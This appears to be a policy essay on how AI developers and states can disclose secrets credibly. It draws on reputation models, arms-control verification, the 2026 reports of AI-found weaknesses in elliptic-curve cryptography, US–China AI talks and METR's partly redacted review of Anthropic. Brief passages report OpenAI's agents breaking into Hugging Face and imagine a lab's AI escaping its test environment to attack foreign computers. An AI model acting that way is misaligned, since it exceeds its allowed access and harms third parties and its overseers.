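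Developers also make promises, such as Anthropic's undertaking to release its hidden vulnerability reports by a deadline. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) analyses a patient player who announces what it will do and then may or may not do it. The player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for keeping its word if its audience is unsure which actions are available to it at the time. If the audience knows that every action is always available, the player may do badly, because listeners can come to treat an attractive promise as the mark of an opportunist, and then even an honest player gains nothing by making one. When some actions are sometimes unavailable, an honest player has to announce whatever it can do, so listeners can't dismiss any announcement so easily.

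### Whether states remember bluffs

Fearon argued that states should ignore announcements that a bluffer would also make. Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen*, from 2002, explains why diplomats can still be worth listening to. States face each other in repeated disputes, and if a state's bluff fails, others disregard its threats for some time. A state will therefore concede a minor dispute instead of bluffing if it wants others to believe its threats in a major one. Conceding may make the state look weak, but it preserves the state's reputation for honesty.

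Sartori's main historical case is China in 1950. Chinese leaders had threatened to take Taiwan but did not act after the American Seventh Fleet moved into the strait. In early October, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials dismissed the warning as a bluff, and within weeks Chinese forces were fighting American troops. The case fits the theory, but the officials also doubted China's military strength and distrusted the ambassador, so they might have dismissed the warning even if China had never bluffed about Taiwan.

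In *Honest Threats*, also from 2002, Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith attach reputations to individual leaders. If foreign governments distrust only the leader who bluffed, voters can restore their country's credibility by replacing that leader. This gives leaders who fear losing office a strong personal reason to be honest, so foreign governments can believe them. It works best where voters can easily remove a leader.

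A company's directors could similarly dismiss a chief executive who lied, but the company itself would then lose less from the lie. If a new chief executive restored trust after two periods, the company in the earlier example would lose 1.7 instead of 9.

Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) argues that leaders facing a threat pay little attention to an adversary's past conduct. They ask whether the adversary has the power to carry out the threat and cares enough about the issue to do so. Press examined what officials said to each other in private during the crises before the Second World War and the later crises over Berlin and Cuba.

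The most striking evidence comes from Berlin, where from 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for settling the city's status and let them pass. Press found that Western officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew, though they should have stopped taking them seriously if past bluffs mattered. Press also points out that Hitler's case in 1939 for expecting Britain and France to stay out rested largely on their military weakness, although people who believe that reputation matters often quote his remark that year that his enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich.

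Private records are limited evidence because officials argue about what is in doubt and may not state the assumptions they share. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo looked instead at which states faced challenges, and found that states that had backed down were more likely to be challenged again. Like Press, they studied reputations for resolve, but a state with a poor reputation for standing firm can still be truthful about what weapons it has.

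Press's argument is hard to apply to AI because power is itself in dispute. An American official in 1961 could judge a Soviet threat partly by counting missiles. A rival can't directly measure the abilities of an unreleased model, so it has to estimate them from the developer's computing power, staff and previously released models. Developers with strong public results will find it easier to convince others of their secret results, even if nobody considers them especially honest.

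The rumours of November 2026 support this. Scott Aaronson had written that he was "virtually certain" the leading laboratories had important results in codebreaking. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) recounts how others turned this into a story that AI could factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Neither company had commented, so the story's credibility could not have come from their honesty. The outlet thought the story had some credibility because of AI's recent results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and two weaknesses that Google DeepMind's agents had found in 1,024-bit RSA systems.

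*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that by 30 November Germany's federal cybersecurity office was reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. Zvi (2026) later judged, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that much of the early talk came from misreading Aaronson. A record of impressive results had made both true and false rumours easier to believe.

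### What honesty leaves unprotected

A trusted discloser can keep its method secret, but it can't avoid existence leakage, which is revealing that the capability is possible. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a practical attack on some cipher can be found, and a 20 per cent chance that the discloser has found one. If a trusted announcement makes the rival 95 per cent sure that the discloser has an attack, the rival must also be at least 95 per cent sure that one can be found. A proof that left the rival equally confident would have given it no more information about whether to start looking.

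How much of its lead the discloser saves therefore depends on where its leakage comes from. The developer that loses 2 months of its lead with the first disclosure and 0.1 months with each of the next three would save only about nine days, even if the rival trusted it so completely that a single sentence could replace all four. A developer that would otherwise lose 6 months by explaining its training method would save far more.

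The discloser's honesty also does not restrain the rival. A rival that believes the announcement can begin its own search or build a countermeasure, which can do harm even when the discloser has told the truth. Restraining the rival would require it to have a reputation of its own to protect, or norms like those among French chefs.

A reputation for honesty even makes some secrets harder to keep. Nobody learns much when a known bluffer denies having a capability or boasts of several that it lacks. An honest developer can't falsely deny a capability or hide it among false claims, so people study exactly what it says and what it leaves out.

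### The statement of 5 December 2026

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and came with no demonstration, so it is a good test of how much people will believe without proof. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, noted that nobody had said whether the findings weakened the affected systems or broke them completely.

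Readers had some reason to trust the companies. In July, Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and a weakened version of AES in enough detail for cryptographers to examine, and outsiders had since confirmed several mathematical results from both companies. Readers also had evidence from outside the companies. The NSA had already said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected further confirmation from British officials and from Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites. Prince said his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". Because of this outside evidence, nobody can tell from this episode how many people would have believed the two companies alone.

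The companies also had an incentive to be honest about the main claim. If they had invented the weaknesses, the government specialists who received their reports would have found out quickly, and the companies would have lost official trust for little gain. The claim therefore belongs in the top left of the table, where even a modest reputation is enough.

Their assurance that there was no immediate threat is harder to evaluate. Caputo and colleagues describe the statements that day as a coordinated effort to ease fears after a week of falling cryptocurrency prices. Companies and officials trying to calm people would probably say this whether the danger was a year away or ten, and outsiders may wait a long time to learn which. But they also urged everyone to replace the affected systems quickly, which they would have been less likely to do if they only wanted to calm people.

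People worked out what the algorithm probably was even though it was withheld. Like Wang, the cryptographer Valsorda found clues in the NSA's advice of 2 December (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). The agency had told administrators to look for several kinds of cryptography, nearly all of which used elliptic curves of about 256 bits or older methods already out of favour. RSA was not on the list, and the agency accepted it and a larger curve, P-384, as temporary substitutes. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, since the warning came from AI companies and mentioned no advance in building quantum ones.

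int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) lists other clues from that week. The Information had reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen's warning covered four fields. If a rival had thought each equally likely to contain the discovery, the report would have left it with four possibilities, and the NSA's advice then pointed to one. Bruce Schneier wrote on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256, the most common of the 256-bit curves, was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which can mean only that it is weaker than its designers intended.

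The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi found the advice less revealing, pointing out that the NSA had dropped P-256 a decade earlier, so the curve's absence from the approved list was weak evidence of a new attack. His objection to reading much into the list alone is fair, but it does not explain the agency's sudden hurry.

A few hours before the joint statement, Cook (2026) passed on a precise version of the rumour in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. Attacks on an *N*-bit elliptic curve were thought to need about 2^(*N*/2) operations, and the new one was said to need about 2^(*N*/3), which would reduce the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85. Cook estimated that the energy to break one key might cost around $100 million, though other rough calculations ranged from $10 million to $1 billion. If the rumour is right, a large government could afford to attack a few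 valuable keys but an ordinary criminal could not, which would fit the assurance that the threat to the public was not immediate.

On 7 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and OpenAI had largely reproduced the finding in November. The companies have not confirmed the report, and the site labels the story a rumour. If the report is accurate, the type of cryptography and the rough dates, which the companies had chosen to withhold, became public within two days, but the method did not.

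Defenders acted before anyone had shown them proof. Google's Chrome team announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 its browser would stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. On the same day, the owners of four bitcoin wallets inactive for nearly seventeen years moved 50 bitcoins from each to more secure addresses, although they gave no reason. Attackers had the same information, but they had no reason to announce how they were using it.

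The companies restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures may hinder an attacker who depends on those models, but not a state with capable models of its own.

The NSA could have hidden the target better by giving vaguer advice. Prince, for example, told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which left an attacker with more to search. But administrators who followed that advice might have abandoned RSA, which the NSA was recommending as a stopgap for systems that could not yet move to the new standards. The agency had to be specific to be useful, and readers could draw conclusions from its list because they expected the advice to be sincere.

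The episode will add to the companies' reputation only if someone eventually checks what they said. A foreign government that has never seen the findings can't count the statement as true or false. The companies have not promised to publish the mathematics once most systems have moved to the new standards.

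## Step-by-step transparency between states

States have long disclosed secrets to rivals. In arms control, they let rivals count missiles, measure explosions or visit factories, usually to prove something about their intentions as well as their weapons. Showing a missile proves that a state has one, but not that its intentions are peaceful, because an aggressive state could show the same missile.

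### Osgood's small initiatives

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed building trust in steps. He saw the arms race as a cycle in which each side answered the other's threatening moves with its own, and thought conciliatory moves could work the same way. The United States would announce a modest concession, carry it out without waiting for a promise in return, and invite the Soviet Union to respond with a concession of its own choosing. If it did, the next American concession could be larger. Osgood called this *graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, or GRIT.

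He attached strict conditions. No step could weaken America's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and the Soviet Union had to be able to check that each step had happened. The steps had to be spread across different subjects and places so that they didn't create a serious weakness in any one of them. The United States also had to keep taking steps for a while without a Soviet response, because a suspicious rival would think the first few were a trick.

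*The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, describes something close to step-by-step transparency between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, responded within days by announcing a halt to the production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they signed a partial test ban.

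Both sides gave up little in the opening steps, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before and the Soviet Union was already relying more on missiles than on bombers. Both leaders had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier and had good reason to want better relations, so it is hard to tell how much the steps themselves achieved.

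A later Soviet initiative got no such reply. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, invited the United States to do the same, and maintained the moratorium for eighteen months. The Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda and continued testing.

### How large the first step has to be

The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) why steps that give up little persuade so few people. In his model, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate with a cooperative rival, an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit it, and neither side knows which kind it faces. An untrustworthy state will gladly make a small concession if the rival then lowers its guard over something bigger, so a step reassures the rival only if an untrustworthy state would have refused to take it.

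A simplified version with assumed numbers shows how large such a step must be. Two states deal with each other twice, and each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy. The stakes in the two rounds add up to 100. If both cooperate in a round, each gains that round's stake. If only one cooperates, it loses the stake, while the other gains three times the stake if untrustworthy and half if trustworthy. If neither cooperates, nobody gains or loses. A state that exploits its rival in the first round gets no cooperation in the second.

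Suppose the first round is worth 20. An untrustworthy state would gain 60 by immediately exploiting a trustworthy rival, but only half of rivals are trustworthy, so it would gain 30 on average. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it gains 20 and then 240 from a trustworthy rival and loses 20 to an untrustworthy one, for an average gain of 120. It will therefore pretend, so its cooperation in the first round is not evidence that it is trustworthy.

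If the first round is worth 60, an untrustworthy state expects 90 from exploiting its rival immediately and only 60 from pretending to be trustworthy, so it exploits and reveals its type. A trustworthy state expects 20 from cooperating and 15 from exploiting, so it cooperates. But if the first round is worth 80, even a trustworthy state does better by exploiting, because it risks too much by cooperating with a rival it doesn't yet know it can trust.

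In this example, the first round must account for between half and two-thirds of the total stakes. Splitting the stakes still helps, because two trustworthy states would not cooperate at all if they had to risk the full 100 in a single round. But if each side thinks the other is less than 36 per cent likely to be trustworthy, no first step is both large enough to expose an untrustworthy state and small enough for a trustworthy one to risk. Hua and Watson's partners could start much smaller because they had dozens of rounds to test each other.

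Kydd applies his model to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union made concessions that an aggressive government would have resisted. Under a treaty signed in 1987, it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 troops, without asking for anything in return.

### Why a cheap disclosure doesn't reassure

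Kydd's condition conflicts with the aim of leaking as little as possible. A state that shares a secret to show good faith reassures its rival because it has given up something valuable. If it finds a way to share less, an untrustworthy state would also lose less by making the same gesture. A disclosure that leaked nothing could still prove a capability, since a state without the capability couldn't produce it, but it wouldn't show how the state meant to use that capability.

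A state can avoid this conflict by making a sacrifice that reveals no secrets. Gorbachev gave up troops and tanks, which weakened the Soviet Union's ability to attack without helping anyone build better tanks. A state with a lead in AI could similarly leave some of its data centres idle where a rival could see them. It would lose time, as it would from a leak, but the rival would gain no knowledge.

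*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two reasons why such payments may still be too small. The first is the *power shift* problem: a state that expects powerful AI to give it a decisive advantage may accept almost any loss today to exploit that advantage later. In the example above, with trust at 50 per cent, the first round must be worth at least as much as the second. If the second round were worth ten times as much, the minimum value of the first would also rise tenfold.

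The second problem is *type shift*, meaning that a state's intentions can change. An election may bring in a more aggressive government, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once they have the power. A sacrifice by today's government is therefore weak evidence of what the state will do in five years. The paper describes better prospects for cases where the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, because a modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent a war.

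### Inspections that reveal too much

A state may have to open itself to a rival's inspectors to show that it is keeping an arms agreement. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn where the state is vulnerable, and their government could use that knowledge in a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem is why rivals so seldom limit their weapons, even though both would save money by doing so. An agreement is possible only if some level of access provides enough assurance without exposing too much.

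Suppose two states would each save 10 by not building a weapon. One worries that the other will cheat, in which case it would lose 30 unless an inspection detected the cheating in time. Each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. Three inspections would still have a 34 per cent chance of missing it, for an expected loss of 10.3. That is more than the 10 saved, so the worried state needs a fourth inspection.

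If each inspection exposes weaknesses that would mean a loss of 2 for the inspected state, four inspections mean a loss of 8, and it will accept the agreement. If the loss is 3 per inspection, it can accept only three, and no number satisfies both sides. The worried state could offer compensation for a fourth inspection, but it could not make a binding promise to ignore what its inspectors saw.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons that year, but it obstructed UN inspectors, particularly at sites belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein from coups.

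Iraq had reason to fear what the inspectors would learn. In December 1998, after they had left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, hitting security and Republican Guard sites as well as suspected weapons sites. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had largely disarmed, but it could not prove this without helping governments that wanted to remove its leader.

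Besides fearing exposure, Saddam wanted Iran to believe that he might still have chemical weapons. American officials had also suggested that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power, so he might have gained little by proving that he had disarmed.

The type of technology also matters. Daley summarises work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may hold unrelated commercial secrets. AI data centres fall in between. They are easy to find, but the same chips can serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day.

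### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. At one stage it asked for twenty visits a year. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed, from a conversation with an American negotiator, that this would be enough, but the negotiator denied having said so. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven, and Khrushchev would not go above three.

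Suppose 50 tremors a year look suspicious and inspectors visit some at random. If one is a secret test, three visits have a 6 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one are 50 and 81 per cent. The difference between three and seven visits therefore mattered for catching a long series of tests, but neither was enough to catch a single one reliably. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

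Daley points out that no technical expert had derived either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which both sides of the American debate over a test ban chose the technical assumptions that suited them. A tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and a later American experiment in a salt dome weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. Opponents of a ban emphasised this possibility, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity secretly and how much a state would lose if caught.

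The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside. It left out underground tests, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Both continued testing underground for decades.

No inspector ever visited, so nobody learned whether a few visits would have built trust. The Soviet Union feared espionage, and inspectors travelling around the country might have exposed its recent exaggeration of its stock of long-range missiles. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960 and had already shown that the missile force was small, so a handful of visits to earthquake sites would probably have revealed little more. Politics was a harder obstacle, because Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty and Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections.

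### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

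Much of the disagreement was about geology. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test could overestimate its power by a factor of two or three. Seismologists knew about the difference but disagreed about its exact size.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into the ground near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments recorded how quickly it shortened. A more powerful explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the team could calculate the explosion's power from that speed. The Soviet team used a similar method, and both countries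 also recorded the tremors at distant seismic stations.

Neither host let the visitors see how its nuclear device worked. A cable near a nuclear explosion can pick up an electrical pulse that carries information about the device's design, so the two sides agreed on equipment to block it. The visitors learned how powerful the explosion was and something about the rock, the site and how the other side operated.

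The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström (1989) later estimated from distant recordings that the Soviet explosion was about 113 kilotons, close to what the teams had measured on site. This gave both governments good evidence that seismometers outside the Soviet Union could measure its tests accurately.

The experiment also let the United States learn more from seismic recordings it had been collecting for decades. Once seismologists knew the power of one explosion in Kazakhstan, they could reinterpret their recordings of many earlier ones. If the Soviet Union had kept to the limit, it had little reason to mind, because the corrected figures would help to clear it.

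The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none in September, and it came into force in December. The experiment gave negotiators a tested method and senators a reason to vote for the treaty. But seismologists had been saying for years that the existing methods were good enough, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had broadly agreed with them in May 1988. Relations had improved greatly by then, so the experiment may have done as much to let politicians change their position as to teach them anything new. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the new rules took effect.

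### Twenty years of shared seismology

The Group of Scientific Experts worked much more slowly. An international disarmament committee in Geneva set it up in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could pool seismic data to monitor a complete nuclear test ban. No such ban was close, but the group included experts from both sides of the Cold War, and they could design and test a monitoring system while their governments disagreed about whether to have one.

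The Group of Scientific Experts, which developed a seismic network for detecting nuclear tests, increased the amount of data countries shared in stages. In its first large trial in 1984, stations in 37 countries mainly exchanged summary figures, such as when a tremor arrived and how strong it was. In the second in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings of the ground's movement, from which an analyst can learn far more. The third began in 1995 with a prototype international data centre near Washington. Negotiators used much of this work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and the stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

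The trials leaked very little, because seismic data reveal almost nothing about how a country designs its weapons. Participants could therefore share more at each stage without giving up much, and they learned whether the equipment, communications and foreign colleagues were reliable. In the nuclear record, this is the strongest evidence for taking small steps, although the participants were building trust in a measuring system more than in each other's intentions.

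Even this success depended on politics. Treaty negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and several nuclear powers had stopped testing. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when monitoring technology was better than ever, and the treaty has still not come into force. Daley takes the group's work as evidence that joint technical tests can come before political agreement, but notes that there won't be two decades for such tests with AI.

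### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley argues that AI may worsen the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. AI could let inspectors learn more about compliance from less access, but the same analysis also extracts more secrets from whatever the inspected state reveals, such as a long series of reports on chip use.

In the inspection example, suppose that better analysis raises the chance that a visit uncovers cheating from 30 to 50 per cent, so that two visits are enough instead of four. If the inspected state still loses 2 from each visit, its total loss falls from 8 to 4. But if better analysis also triples the loss from each visit, the total rises to 12. That is more than the state saves by agreeing, so it would reject an agreement that it would have accepted with less capable inspectors. Better analysis helps only if the loss from each visit grows by a smaller factor than the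 required number of visits falls.

Daley's main argument is that these effects reinforce each other. A state that fears what a rival may infer will restrict the data it provides. The rival is then less sure whether the state is cheating, so it asks for more access. Politicians who oppose the agreement point to the remaining uncertainty and call for a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more afraid of espionage.

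AI also gives opponents many ways to argue that an agreement is unverifiable. A state could split one large training run between several companies or countries. If it found a more efficient training method, it could stay below the limit on computing power and still build a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Models can gain abilities after training if they have more computing power to reason with. Some of these objections will expose real defects, and others will be attempts to block the agreement.

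Daley suggests that outsiders test such claims using scenarios both sides agree on in advance, with open funding and independent repetition. A trusted panel could publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. This would slow the cycle but not end it, since the two governments would still have to trust the panel.

The nuclear record suggests that the cycle is avoidable in some cases. Steady improvements in seismology between 1963 and 1996 made a test ban easier to monitor without making it much more dangerous to accept, because better seismometers don't reveal much about a country's weapons. Daley's concern is strongest where the data that prove compliance also reveal the secret. Records of how a laboratory uses its chips are much more likely to do this than seismic recordings are.

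He also assumes that both states want to reduce surprises. If one of them expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to accept monitoring, however well the inspectors protect its secrets.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism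 ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. According to the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the next round of the dialogue would take place in November.

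Bessent described the plans for that round in a speech on 10 November. The two sides would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump announced that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but told an interviewer that they "didn't get into the definition". The next day, Bessent said that one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports this, does not mention a separate round of the dialogue or whether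 the channel was working.

| Subject | What the governments have announced | What they have not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both agreed in September to set one up | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| Testing of models | The United States expected to exchange methods | Which methods, and whether either side would share results |
| Military use | Bessent says both leaders want humans involved | How either side could check |
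| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump says both leaders favour them | What they are |

The gaps in the first row come from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the leaders met.

So far, neither government has publicly disclosed a capability, a test result or an incident to the other through these talks. Their agreement about military decisions rests only on each side's word. To check it, each would have to examine the other's command systems, which are among the last things a state would show a rival.

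By Osgood's standards, the signals around the talks were also confusing. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", even though his Treasury Secretary had just proposed the alert system. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes the mismatch between public and private positions. Trump has also said he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

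An untrustworthy state would agree to a hotline as readily as a trustworthy one, so in Kydd's model the agreement should reassure nobody. But a hotline may be useful even without trust. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says it requires only that both sides accept they are vulnerable. He would like named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, so that each side can quickly find out whether the other meant to do harm.

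American and Soviet negotiators settled some of these questions in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The US–China record is less encouraging, since US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Companies would also have to take part, because they run the models and usually learn of an incident first, but no one has announced a role for them.

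A useful alert would reveal something about the sender's AI. If a Chinese laboratory's AI broke out of its test environment and attacked foreign computers, a warning to Washington would reveal that China had an AI able to do this. The details that would help American defenders might also show how it worked. In Ding's model, laboratories report more dangers when they can tell defenders confidentially, because their competitors don't find out, but the US–China channel gives the warning directly to the competitor.

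Some Americans value the talks for this kind of leakage. Jeannette Chu, a former US export-control official in Beijing, argued in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI, and that refusing to talk would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chow (2026) reported her remarks in a Hong Kong newspaper article, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A Chinese official who read them would have good reason to say less in the next round.

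Suspicion of leakage can also end an exchange that is working. From 1994 to 1999, American and Chinese nuclear scientists met to discuss how to store nuclear material safely and verify arms reductions. They agreed in advance what they could discuss, and shared procedures and general techniques instead of weapon designs. The programme ended around the time a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Although the accusation was about espionage more broadly, it made meetings between the two countries' weapons scientists politically impossible.

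Both governments will probably find it easiest to report incidents that the other would soon discover anyway. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and the attack became public. An official alert about a similar incident would leak almost nothing new. It would show only that the channel worked and that the sender was willing to admit an embarrassment. But a government that regularly made such admissions would give its rival some reason to believe a more serious warning later.

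Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different sequence of steps to the UN Security Council in September. Countries would first make small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to check each other's compliance, and set up a global alert system last. The United States and China have begun with the alert system, which requires neither side to open a laboratory or a data centre to the other.

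## Ways to prove more while exposing less

A discloser can leak less at each step by showing the rival only a conclusion. The discloser can give the evidence to an outside expert or a sealed computer, or keep it and use a mathematical protocol to show that the claim is true.

### An outsider who sees the evidence

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the eleven-week study. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

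METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

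METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact anything that was not already public, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

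Readers could see the estimate, its margin of error and how much it changed under other assumptions. A table also showed which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But readers could not examine the evidence that had persuaded METR most, or judge whether another expert would have interpreted it the same way. This is a serious gap because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

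An outsider can correct a company's public statements without publishing its secrets. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was making its research less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

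Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, and a reviewer would endorse a true claim 90 per cent of the time and a false one 15 per cent of the time. The reviewer's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it raises the reader's confidence to 60 per cent. An endorsement from a second, independent reviewer would raise it to 90 per cent. A second endorsement from the same reviewer would add less, because anything that misled the reviewer the first time could do so again. METR acknowledged after a 2025 review of another Anthropic report that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

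Many readers believed METR's conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment led many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner. A foreign government would probably give the assessment less weight, since METR is American and depended on Anthropic for access.

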